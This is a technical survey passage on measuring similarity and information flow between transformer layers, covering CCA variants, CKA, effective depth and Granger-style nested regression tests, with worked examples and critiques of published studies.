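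If the activations are jointly Gaussian, the canonical correlations also give the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one layer reduces uncertainty about the other. Within one pair of canonical variables, knowing the source's variable reduces the variance of the target's from 1 to $1 - \rho^2$. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so uncertainty falls by $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$. Different pairs are uncorrelated, which for Gaussian variables means independent, and whitening leaves mutual information unchanged. The contributions therefore add up:

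$$I(X;Y) = -\tfrac12 \sum_i \log\left(1 - \rho_i^2\right).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A correlation of 0.5 contributes 0.14 nats, 0.9 contributes 0.83 and 0.99 contributes 1.96. The contribution grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, so one nearly perfect pair can contribute more than a dozen moderate ones combined. For activations that are not Gaussian, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the mutual information.

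### Where CCA and regression disagree

Unlike regression, CCA gives the same result when the two layers are swapped. For example, if a source layer has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances 99 and 1, and the target layer copies only the second, the source predicts the target perfectly, but the target predicts just 1 per cent of the source's total variance. The canonical correlation is 1 in both directions.

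The more important difference is how the two methods treat variance. Suppose both layers have two dimensions, with variances 99 and 1. The low-variance dimension is identical in the two layers, and the high-variance dimensions are unrelated to it and to each other. Then

$$S_{XX} = S_{YY} = \begin{pmatrix} 99 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{XY} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

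Whitening divides the first dimension by $\sqrt{99}$ and leaves the second unchanged, so the whitened cross-covariance equals $S_{XY}$ and the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. A regression predicts 1 of the 100 units of variance, so the pooled R² is 0.01. If the layers shared the high-variance dimension instead, the canonical correlations would still be 1 and 0, but R² would be 0.99.

Kornblith and colleagues give the general relation. When the target is no wider than the source,

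$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i v_i \rho_i^2}{\sum_i v_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the amount of the target's variance that lies along its $i$-th canonical variable. Pooled R² is thus a variance-weighted average of the squared canonical correlations, and $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$ is the unweighted one.

It is not obvious which average is better for a language model. Salfati's experiments on GPT-2 suggest that low-variance directions matter, but CCA gives full weight to directions that may contain mostly noise.

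### SVCCA, PWCCA and ridge CCA

Several variants of CCA take into account how much variance each direction explains. SVCCA (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first applies a singular value decomposition to each layer and keeps enough directions to explain 99 per cent of the variance. It then runs CCA on those directions and averages the correlations. Raghu and colleagues argue that many of the discarded directions are mostly noise. They trained two image-recognition networks from different starting weights and used SVCCA to find the directions that the networks had in common. In a layer with 512 neurons, keeping only the top 25 of these directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the whole layer, without any retraining.

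That result may not carry over to language models. A 99 per cent variance cut-off would remove directions that GPT-2 needs, and it could leave only a handful of directions in models where a few very large dimensions hold most of the variance. SVCCA does not remove the similarity caused by copying between layers either. In a residual network for images, Raghu and colleagues found stripes of high similarity between later and earlier layers and attributed them to the skip connections.

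Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, built on SVCCA, keeps all the directions and weights them:

$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle \mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{x}_j \rangle|.$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ holds the values of the $i$-th canonical variable over all tokens, and $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the $j$-th column of the activations. The weight $\alpha_i$ is large if many dimensions of the layer vary with the canonical variable. Because the weights come from only one layer, swapping the layers can change the score. Squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns PWCCA into exactly the R² for predicting the layer that supplied the weights.

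Ridge CCA adds a penalty κ to the whitening step by replacing $S_{XX}$ with $S_{XX} + \kappa I$, and likewise for $S_{YY}$. Low-variance directions then stay small instead of growing to variance 1. The singular values are no longer correlations and shrink towards zero as κ grows, so scores with different penalties are comparable only after normalisation. Kornblith and colleagues considered ridge CCA but decided against it for exploratory work. Choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation, and the choice depends on the sample size.

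### Too many dimensions for the number of tokens

Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix does not change the CCA result. Raghu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the next layer's weights could undo the multiplication. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property is uninformative when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

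If $n$ tokens have linearly independent activation vectors, some invertible matrix maps them to any other set of $n$ independent vectors. A measure that is unchanged by invertible matrices therefore cannot distinguish the layer from any other such layer, including one filled with random numbers. With 4,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, every canonical correlation between two such layers is 1. Adding tokens helps only gradually. Even pure noise gives sizeable canonical correlations in moderate samples, so scores need to be calibrated against shuffled data.

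Kornblith and colleagues also object to the invariance itself. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions, and gradient descent learns fastest along such directions. A measure that ignores scale gives two networks the same score whether they share only their high-variance directions or only their low-variance ones. This objection seems stronger when comparing separate networks than when comparing layers of one transformer, because each transformer block starts by multiplying the residual stream by learned matrices, which can amplify a low-variance direction.

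Their alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For centred matrices, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

One can also compute CKA by taking the dot product between every two tokens' activations in each layer, then taking the cosine similarity between the two layers' tables of dot products. CKA is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation or reflection and an overall change of scale. It remains usable when there are more dimensions than tokens, and it weights directions by their variance in both layers.

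The two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The only difference between the columns is which dimension the layers share.

| Measure | Shared dimension has 1% of the variance | Shared dimension has 99% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% cut-off | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.09 | 0.91 |
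| Ridge CCA, largest value with κ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Pooled R² | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on networks that shared an architecture but started from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was the corresponding layer. The first column gives results for small convolutional networks, which process images. The second gives results for the encoders of translation transformers, using states for 75,804 tokens taken after each addition to the residual stream.

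| Measure | Correct matches, convolutional networks (%) | Correct matches, transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |

The paper is best known for the first column, in which CCA does no better than chance. In the residual stream of a transformer, the ranking of the methods is almost reversed, and plain CCA, summarized by the mean squared correlation, beats linear CKA by more than 20 percentage points. The case against CCA is therefore weaker for transformers, provided that tokens far outnumber dimensions. CKA also revealed a consistent difference in feature scale between the transformer's attention and feed-forward blocks, which CCA cannot detect.

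### How training objectives change the layers

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) is an early application of PWCCA to transformers. It compared models trained for three different tasks: translation, next-token prediction, and masked-token prediction as in BERT. All had 6 layers of 512 dimensions, the same training data and the same starting weights. The paper examined only the encoder of the translation model. The layer comparison used all tokens from 5,000 sentences, more than 100,000 tokens, which is ample for 512 dimensions.

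In the translation model, each layer changed the activations less than the layer before it, but the change did not decline steadily in the next-token and masked models. Voita and colleagues connect this difference with what the models have to output. A next-token model has to replace information about the current token with a prediction, and a masked model has to encode the context and then recover the missing token. The translation encoder only has to pass the sentence on to the decoder. Since the three models share an architecture, copying by the residual stream cannot by itself explain the difference.

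At any given layer, models trained on different tasks differed far more from one another than models trained on the same task from different starting weights did. The next-token model differed most from the other two, perhaps partly because it processes each token using only the preceding context, while the others use the whole sentence.

Voita and colleagues repeated the comparison for groups of tokens. Frequent tokens changed more between layers than rare ones throughout the translation model. The same was true in the next-token model, although the difference faded towards the top. In the masked model, rare tokens changed more than frequent ones in the upper layers, where the model reconstructs the token. Some of the effect of frequency could come from the measure. The residual stream carries token identity between layers, but a group of very frequent tokens contains few distinct words,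 so identity accounts for less of the variation within the group.

Voita and colleagues measured a token's influence by preventing other tokens from attending to it in one layer and recording how much those tokens' activations changed. Because this is an intervention, PWCCA measures the size of a causal effect in this experiment. Rare tokens had more influence than frequent ones, and the difference was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the next-token model. The difference disappeared when the researchers retrained both models with a tenth of the input tokens replaced at random, which suggests that the models had learned to rely too heavily on rare words.

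The study also estimated mutual information between the input token and the activation at its position, after sorting the activations into 10,000 clusters. The estimate fell with depth in the next-token model. In the masked model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers, which is possible because attention can bring the information back from other positions. Both curves measure only the information left after clustering. The exact activation in a next-token model still identifies the token at every layer, by the injectivity result in the first section.

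### Rising correlation and falling mutual information

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that correlation between successive stages of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream rose with depth while estimated mutual information fell. They recorded the stream at the last token of each of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, before every attention block and every feed-forward block, giving 64 stages.

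Fernando and Guitchounts measured correlation and mutual information between each dimension and only that same dimension at the next stage. Correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and mostly increased in later ones. Mutual information dropped sharply in the early layers, most steeply across feed-forward blocks. Neither measurement was CCA, which would have been useless here because every canonical correlation is 1 with 1,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions.

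They describe the high correlations as unexpected, because a transformer need not keep a given kind of information in a given dimension. But the residual stream copies information from one layer to the next, which makes high correlations likely.

The fall in mutual information is harder to explain, because for a Gaussian pair mutual information should rise with the correlation, from 0.51 nats at 0.8 to 1.16 nats at 0.95. Fernando and Guitchounts call the result an "apparent paradox" and suggest that the model spreads information over more dimensions while linear relationships replace complex nonlinear ones. More mundane explanations are also possible.

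A few extreme values can dominate the correlation. Suppose a dimension contains independent noise of variance 1 at both stages, except that in 1 per cent of passages both values are raised by 30. The correlation is 0.90, and a Gaussian pair with that correlation would share about 0.83 nats. The actual mutual information is below 0.06 nats, because the two stages share only whether the passage is one of the exceptions.

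Repeated tokens could have the opposite effect in the earliest layers. Passages that end in the same token begin with identical embeddings, so the values in each dimension form tight clusters. Two stages with matching clusters can have high mutual information even if their relation is not very linear. As context spreads the clusters out, mutual information could fall while the correlation rises.

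The estimate might also depend on the scale of the activations. The study's printed formula adds up estimated probability density values without multiplying each by the area it covers. If the code does the same over a fixed number of points, doubling the scale of the activations at both stages would cut the estimate to a quarter, although true mutual information does not depend on scale. Activations grow through the layers, and Fernando and Guitchounts note that the fall in mutual information coincides with this growth. Repeating the estimate after dividing each dimension by its standard deviation would show whether scale affects the result.

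Later layers do not lose information about the text under any of these explanations. If 1,000 different passages produce 1,000 different states at each layer, each state identifies its passage within the sample, and the mutual information between the full states of any two layers is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information as a way to compare layers on similar grounds, because it is the same for every pair of layers in an invertible network.

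### Effective depth

CKA can also summarise a whole stack of layers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define effective depth by a weighted sum over the distances between layers. For a model with $L$ layers it simplifies to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathrm{CKA}(H^i, H^j)},$$

which is 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, with each layer also paired with itself. It equals 1 if all layers are the same up to rotation and scale, and $L$ if no two layers have anything in common.

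A transformer's effective depth would be low even if every layer added something new. Suppose the stream starts from zero and all updates are uncorrelated and have the same covariance matrix. For $i < j$, the state after layer $j$ is the state after layer $i$ plus $j - i$ more updates, and the CKA between the two states is $i/j$. With three layers, the similarities are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3. Counting each twice and adding 3 for the layers paired with themselves gives a total of 6, so effective depth is 9/6 = 1.5. With $L$ layers, it is $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2.

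Gahtan and colleagues compared sixteen decoder models with this reference value. They ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through each model and averaged the activations over each passage, so each row of the data matrix represents a passage rather than a token. Fifteen models fell 21 to 44 per cent below the reference. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference | Average CKA |
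|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 0.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 0.43 |

The reference corresponds to an average CKA of just over 0.5, so the layers in most of these models are more alike than accumulation alone would make them. Gahtan and colleagues recalculated the reference with each model's actual update sizes and starting state, and all sixteen models were below it. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, all sixteen were above it. The extra resemblance therefore seems to come mainly from correlated updates. The average CKA between consecutive updates ranged from 0.60 to 0.85 in the six models for which they report it.

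Gemma is the exception because its activations are very large. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length, Gemma also fell below the reference. All the other models were below it both with this scaling and after the researchers removed the direction with the most variance.

A low effective depth does not require training. According to the paper, models with random weights stay in the same low range as trained ones when effective depth is divided by the number of layers. That division makes differences look small. Without it, training raised the effective depth of Llama-3.1-8B from about 1.1 to 1.47, still below the reference, and lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B from about 1.5 to 1.09.

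Gahtan and colleagues caution that the measure is not a count of the layers a model uses, a capability score, or a guide to which layers could be removed. Updates can be important even when the states they produce remain similar. CKA also ignores rotations, so a layer that rotated the whole stream would leave the score unchanged. The results cover only decoder models on one collection of text, and other text could give different values.

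## Granger-style tests of what an earlier layer adds

Ridge regression and canonical correlation compare two layers at a time. A Granger-style test checks whether one set of activations improves the prediction of another when the regression already includes a third, such as the layer in between. The full state of a transformer layer determines every later layer, so an earlier layer would add nothing if the prediction from the layer in between were perfect.

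### Granger's definition and the two regressions

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, wanted a definition of causality that economists could test on time series. Let $U$ be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and let $\sigma^2(X \mid U)$ be the error variance of the best prediction of $X$ from it. Then $Y$ causes $X$ if

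$$\sigma^2(X \mid U) < \sigma^2(X \mid U - Y),$$

where $U - Y$ is the same information without the past of $Y$.

Nobody can observe all of $U$, so Granger used a chosen set of series instead. He also replaced the best predictor with the best linear predictor. He warned that the test can indicate spurious causality if the set omits a series that drives both $X$ and $Y$.

The linear form compares two nested regressions, which means that the second contains all the predictors of the first. Write $y$ for the target, $z$ for the variables already in the regression and $x$ for the source:

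$$\text{restricted:}\quad y = \alpha + Bz + e \qquad\qquad \text{full:}\quad y = \alpha' + B'z + Cx + e'$$

For a target with one dimension, let $\mathrm{RSS}_r$ and $\mathrm{RSS}_f$ be the sums of squared errors of the restricted and full regressions. The F-statistic is

$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_r - \mathrm{RSS}_f)/q}{\mathrm{RSS}_f/(n-k)},$$

with $n$ tokens, $q$ added predictors and $k$ coefficients in the full regression. If $C = 0$ and the errors are independent and normal, $F$ follows a known distribution, which supplies a p-value. The usual measure of the size of the gain is the log ratio of the residual variances,

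$$G = \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(e)}{\mathrm{var}(e')}.$$

Suppose $z$ alone gives an R² of 0.60 on 1,000 tokens, and adding a one-dimensional source raises it to 0.62. Then $F = 0.02/(0.38/997) \approx 52$, far larger than chance would produce, but $G = \ln(0.40/0.38)$ is only 0.05. Unlike $G$, $F$ grows with the number of tokens, so a tiny gain can be highly statistically significant.

Both numbers become unreliable when the predictors are whole layers. With 10,000 tokens and layers of 4,096 dimensions, the restricted regression leaves 5,903 degrees of freedom and the full one leaves 1,807. Adding a source of pure noise therefore cuts the squared error on the fitting tokens by about 69 per cent, which gives a $G$ of about 1.2. The F distribution also requires independent errors and no ridge penalty, and penalised fits to tokens from the same documents meet neither condition. It is safer to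 report the difference in held-out R² between the regressions and to take p-values from permutations.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, handle targets with many dimensions by replacing each variance in $G$ with the determinant of the residual covariance matrix. Choosing the determinant over the total error variance matters in the same way as choosing CCA over pooled R². Suppose the restricted regression leaves two uncorrelated errors with variances 99 and 1, and adding the source halves the smaller variance. The total error variance falls by half a per cent, from 100 to 99.5, but the determinant falls from 99 to 49.5, so $G = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

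### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced, measures the same kind of gain as a reduction in uncertainty. With $H$ for entropy,

$$T = H(y \mid z) - H(y \mid z, x).$$

If the variables are jointly Gaussian, the entropy formula from the previous section gives $T = \tfrac12 \ln(\mathrm{var}(e)/\mathrm{var}(e'))$, so $G = 2T$. Barnett and colleagues proved this equivalence for any number of dimensions. In the example above, $T$ is about 0.026 nats. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) adds that nonlinear versions of the test have no advantage on Gaussian data, because the two linear regressions capture the whole difference in entropy.

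A strong correlation between $x$ and $z$ makes both quantities small. Suppose $y$ is the sum of $x$, $z$ and noise, each with variance 1, and $x$ and $z$ correlate at $r$. Then $G = \ln(2 - r^2)$, which is 0.69 when $x$ and $z$ are uncorrelated and 0.02 when $r = 0.99$, although $y$ depends on $x$ equally in both cases. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) studies this effect in general. Neighbouring layers are often highly correlated, so a small gain is weak evidence that a layer contributes little.

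### Two things that can play the part of time

Granger's definition needs a before and an after. In a transformer, either layer depth or token position can supply them. With depth as time, the regressions are

$$h_t^{\ell+1} = \alpha + B h_t^{\ell} + e_t$$

$$h_t^{\ell+1} = \alpha' + B' h_t^{\ell} + C h_t^{\ell-1} + e'_t,$$

and every token supplies one row of data. An economist usually fits one set of coefficients to the whole series, on the assumption that the same rule applies at every step. Each transformer layer has its own weights, so every value of $\ell$ needs its own fit. Gahtan and colleagues, who also treat the layers as a process in discrete time, warn that trained models are not stationary chains.

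The depth version solves the problem of copying. Both regressions include $h_t^{\ell}$, so without a penalty each leaves the same errors whether it predicts the next state or the next layer update. $G$ is therefore the same for both targets.

Since $h_t^{\ell}$ is $h_t^{\ell-1}$ plus the latest update, giving the full regression both states is the same as giving it the older state and the latest update as separate predictors. It can then weight the two differently, even though the next layer receives only their sum. The restricted regression has to give them the same weights.

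With token position as time, the question is whether recent states of layer $m$ help to predict the next state of layer $k$ beyond layer $k$'s own recent states:

$$h_{t+1}^{k} = \alpha + \sum_{s=0}^{p-1} B_s h_{t-s}^{k} + e_{t+1}$$

$$h_{t+1}^{k} = \alpha' + \sum_{s=0}^{p-1} B'_s h_{t-s}^{k} + \sum_{s=0}^{p-1} C_s h_{t-s}^{m} + e'_{t+1}$$

Here $p$ is the number of past positions in the regression. Using one fit for all positions is more reasonable than using one fit for all layers, because the model applies the same weights at each position. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) also treats token position as time and equates next-token prediction with Granger inference, but its argument is theoretical and includes no measurements on activations.

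### The determinism objection

The objection to the depth version has three steps:

1. On a fixed text, the states of positions 1 to $t$ at layer $\ell$ completely determine the state of position $t$ at layer $\ell+1$, as the first section explained.
2. No further variable can improve a prediction that is already certain. In particular, the transfer entropy from layer $\ell-1$ to layer $\ell+1$, given all those states, is zero.
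3. A positive result must therefore come from the way the test was set up, because layer $\ell-1$ has nothing to add.

Granger himself excluded this situation, writing that his theory is "not relevant for nonstochastic variables". His example was two series that grow linearly, $X_t = bt$ and $Y_t = c(t+1)$. The past of either series predicts $X$ exactly, so he saw no way to decide whether $Y$ was a cause of $X$.

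The objection also applies when token position is treated as time, but for a slightly different reason. The past does not determine the next state, because the next token is new. But by the injectivity result in the first section, the state of layer $k$ at position $t$ in practice identifies the whole text so far. That text also determines the past states of layer $m$, so adding them cannot improve the prediction of an ideal predictor that already has the state of layer $k$.

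The first two steps seem sound for a standard decoder, and the third follows if "add" means adding information rather than having an effect. The objection assumes an ideal predictor that has access to every position and isn't limited to linear maps. *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality* (Chamberlain, 1982) extended Granger's definition beyond the linear case by replacing linear predictors with conditional independence. In practice, tests on activations use linear maps, a few positions and a ridge penalty, and each of these can produce a gain in prediction even when the transfer entropy given the full state is zero.

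### Where a positive gain comes from

Nonlinearity is the simplest source. Let $a$ be a standard normal variable. The earlier layer holds $a$, the middle layer holds $a^3$ and the later layer holds $a$ again. The middle layer determines the later one, which is its cube root. A linear regression can't take cube roots. The second, fourth and sixth moments of $a$ are 1, 3 and 15, so the covariance of $a$ and $a^3$ is 3 and the variance of $a^3$ is 15. The best weight is 3/15 = 0.2, and

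$$R^2 = \frac{3^2}{15 \times 1} = 0.6.$$

Adding the earlier layer raises R² to 1.0. The gain is 0.4, and the transfer entropy is zero.

This example also shows that, for linear regressions between layers, nonzero Granger causality need not imply nonzero transfer entropy. This limits a remark by Barnett and colleagues that the implication holds even when the variables are not Gaussian.

Conditioning on too few positions can produce a gain even if every layer is linear. Suppose the second token starts with the value $x$ and the first token holds $c$, where $x$ and $c$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In each of two layers, attention adds $c$ to the second token's state, so that state goes from $x$ to $x + c$ to $x + 2c$. The middle state alone predicts the last one with an R² of 0.9. Adding the earlier state $x$ to the regression raises R² to 1, because subtracting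 $x$ from the middle state gives $c$. If the restricted regression had included the first token's state, R² would already have been 1 and the earlier layer would have added nothing.

*Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) describes the same kind of error in networks of time series. In tree-shaped networks, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning produces many false links.

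The ridge penalty can also create a gain. Let the source and target both hold $a$, and let the middle layer hold $0.1a$. Over 100 tokens, the sum of squares is about 100 for the source and 1 for the middle layer. With λ = 1, the penalty halves the middle layer's weight, so the prediction is $0.5a$ and R² is 0.75. Adding the source raises R² to 0.9999, although the source contains only information already in the middle layer. Rescaling the layers to equal variance, or choosing a separate penalty for each, reduces this problem.

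### What the test can still measure

The gain in the $a^3$ example is real in the sense that a linear map can extract $a$ from the earlier layer but not from the middle one. Conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information, from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2021), captures this kind of gain. It measures how much a source reduces uncertainty about a target, beyond a baseline, for predictors from a limited family $\mathcal{V}$. This is ordinary conditional information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions, but it depends on what is linearly available when $\mathcal{V}$ is limited to linear maps.

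One can estimate what a layer adds to a baseline by training two probes, one on the baseline and the layer and the other on the baseline and a constant, such as a vector of zeros. The estimate is the difference in their performance. Comparing a probe on the layer alone with a probe on the baseline alone would miss cases in which each contains information the other lacks.

*Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) turned this into a measure of gains between consecutive layers. For layer $l_i$, the gain is the accuracy of a probe on $l_i$ and $l_{i-1}$ together, minus the accuracy of a probe on $l_{i-1}$ alone. The paper applied this measure to seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, using probes that predicted grammatical labels for words. The table shows the layer with the largest gain, averaged over the models.

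| Label to predict | Gain over the embedding | Gain over the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, where it is the word's most frequent one | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| Part of speech, where it is a less frequent one | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Position of the word's syntactic parent | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Position of the parent's parent | 7.0 | 2.0 |

The gain over the embedding is largest in the middle of the model, while the gain over the previous layer is largest near the bottom. For parts of speech, the first three layers supplied about 76 per cent of the total gain, which suggests that the middle layers mostly retain information that appeared earlier. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that less frequent parts of speech emerge earlier than frequent ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

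The share for the first three layers ranged from 47 per cent in the German model to 97 per cent in the Hebrew one, so the average is a poor guide to any single model. The method sets negative gains to zero before adding up the gains. Noise in the accuracies then counts only when it is positive, which probably inflates the shares of layers that add little.

An early peak makes sense given the determinism objection. The probe sees only one position, so the first attention layers can add context that the embedding lacks. Nested regressions are a good way to measure what came from other positions. The restricted regression contains the current position's state at layer $\ell$, and the full regression adds the states of other positions at the same layer. A gain indicates that the next layer contains something the current position did not yet hold in linear form.

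Two studies estimate similar quantities without regression. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measures how much information a model's activations hold about the current token, and how much they hold about the preceding token once the current one is known. Across 47 models, those that performed better tended to hold less information about the current token and more about its local context. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) aims to measure how much information 15 earlier positions at a lower layer add about the top layer's state at the current position, once the lower layer's state at the current position is known. However, its printed formula subtracts the information held by the 15 earlier positions instead of that held by the current position, so as written it measures what the current position adds to the earlier ones.

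In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) introduced InfoRidge, which estimates the mutual information between a layer's update and the next token's embedding, $y$. They describe this as the additional predictive signal gained at that layer. That description is too strong, because InfoRidge does not condition on the previous state. An update that repeats information about $y$ already in the stream scores well but adds nothing. An update that has no information about $y$ can also improve the prediction. For example, if the stream holds $y + r$, where $r$ is unrelated to $y$, an update of $-r$ makes the new state exactly $y$.

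Their other measure is how much information the full state contains about the next token. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Small to continue arithmetic sequences modulo 13 and tested it on that modulus and others. They also recorded the accuracy of predictions made directly from each layer.

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, modulus 13 (%) | Accuracy, other moduli (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
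| 10 | 0.330 | 72.9 | 56.9 |
| 11 | 0.330 | 100 | 42.9 |
| 12 | 0.150 | 100 | 41.4 |

Chang and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where the model generalises best, before later layers begin to memorise. These figures do not fit that interpretation well. Accuracy on other moduli fell between layers 10 and 11, where the estimate did not change. Between layers 11 and 12, the estimate fell by more than half but accuracy hardly changed.

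### Impossible directions as controls

The graph of permitted influences from the first section provides negative controls. On a fixed text, a late layer at position $t$ cannot affect an early layer at position $t+1$. A Granger-style test in that direction can still show a gain, which must come from common causes or the test's setup.

The gain from adding a late layer could easily be large. Suppose a text has a topic $\tau$ with variance 1, and the early layer at each position holds $\tau$ plus independent noise of variance 1. At position 9, a late layer holds the average of the early states at positions 1 to 9. The early state at position 9 predicts the early state at position 10 with an R² of 0.25. Adding the late layer raises the R² to 0.45, because the average is a better estimate of the topic. If the restricted regression includes all nine early states, it already reaches 0.45 and the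 gain disappears.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) attributes temporal correlations in transformer activations to persistent latent variables, which would have the same effect as the topic in this example. Next-token training is another reason to expect a predictive gain. A language model's late layers prepare a prediction of the next token, and the early state at the next position largely reflects which token actually came. In a good model, the late layers will therefore help predict that early state, even though information cannot flow from late layers to early ones.

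The text must not be generated by the model being tested. During generation, the top layer at position $t$ sets the probabilities for the next token, and that token's embedding is the bottom state at position $t+1$, so a late layer can affect an early one.

A second control is to reverse the order of the layers, predicting an earlier layer from the middle layer and then adding the later layer as a predictor. In the $a^3$ example, this gives the same rise from 0.6 to 1.0 as the forward test, so the forward gain is not evidence of the direction of information flow.

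If the forward gain is no larger than the gain in a matched impossible direction, it does not support a claim of transfer. A larger forward gain is only suggestive, because the two tests have different target layers, and one may be easier to predict. A gain in the impossible direction does not rule out a real forward influence, since common causes and influence can occur together.

### Accuracy when the true graph is known

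Researchers can check a Granger-style test directly on simulated time series, because they know which series influence which. Precision is the share of reported links that exist, and recall is the share of existing links that the test reports. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum.

Suppose a random series $Z$ affects $A$ after one step and $B$ after two, and $A$ and $B$ each contain their own noise. The true links are $Z \to A$ and $Z \to B$. A pairwise Granger test considers two series at a time, and a multivariate test conditions on all the others. With unlimited data, these tests would give the following results.

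| Test | Links found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, two steps of history | Z→A, Z→B, A→B | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Multivariate, two steps | Z→A, Z→B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multivariate, one step | Z→A, A→B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Multivariate, two steps, no noise in A or B | Z→A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The pairwise test finds a false link A→B because $A$ reflects $Z$ a step before $B$ does. With one step of history, even the multivariate test finds this false link, and it also misses the true link Z→B. The last row, which has no noise, is closest to a transformer. There, the past of $A$ and the past of $Z$ predict $B$ equally well, so adding one to the other doesn't improve the prediction and the test doesn't detect Z→B.

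Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained a small decoder to forecast each set of simulated series and inferred links from how strongly its forecasts responded to each past value. They used pairwise and multivariate Granger tests as baselines. The simulations varied the number of series, the length of the delays, the type of nonlinearity and whether the rules changed over time. The decoder method's F1 scores matched or exceeded those of the baselines.

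Their transformer analyses external data, so the results do not show how well Granger tests would recover links between its own layers. But the assumptions behind their proof are relevant to such tests. The proof requires independent noise in every series, a history long enough to include all the direct causes, and no exact cancellations that hide a link. Activations computed from a fixed text have no independent noise, so they do not meet the first requirement.

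### Published tests with depth as time

There seems to be no published study that fits nested regressions over the layers of a language model and reports the gains. The nearest is by Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*. They assume that a layer adds little information about the layer two steps later, once the layer in between is known. Because mutual information is hard to estimate at this scale, they test the assumption with CKA. For three consecutive layers, they compute

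$$r = \bigl|\mathrm{CKA}(1,3) - \mathrm{CKA}(1,2)\cdot\mathrm{CKA}(2,3)\bigr|$$

and accept the assumption if the average over the model is below 0.03. In eight Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the averages were between 0.002 and 0.025.

The paper justifies the formula with a product rule that does not hold in general. In the $a^3$ example, the middle layer fully determines the last one, but the CKA values are 0.6, 0.6 and 1, so $r$ is 0.64. The test is also too easy to pass when neighbouring layers are similar. CKA is a cosine, so if both neighbouring pairs have a CKA of $c$, $r$ cannot exceed $1 - c^2$. With $c$ = 0.985, any three layers pass. The study averages each layer's activations over the text before comparing them, which discards the differences between positions.

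Mechanistic Validity, an online collection of instruments for studying transformer components, includes a Granger test between attention heads, *C07 — Granger Causality*. The test predicts a later head from the head with the same number one layer below, then adds an earlier head to see whether the prediction improves. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, and each head has its own weights, so the head one layer below is not a past state of the later head. Conditioning on one head also leaves out nearly all of the residual stream. The page notes that common inputs from the stream can confound the test, and it interprets gains in both directions as a probable sign of a shared cause.

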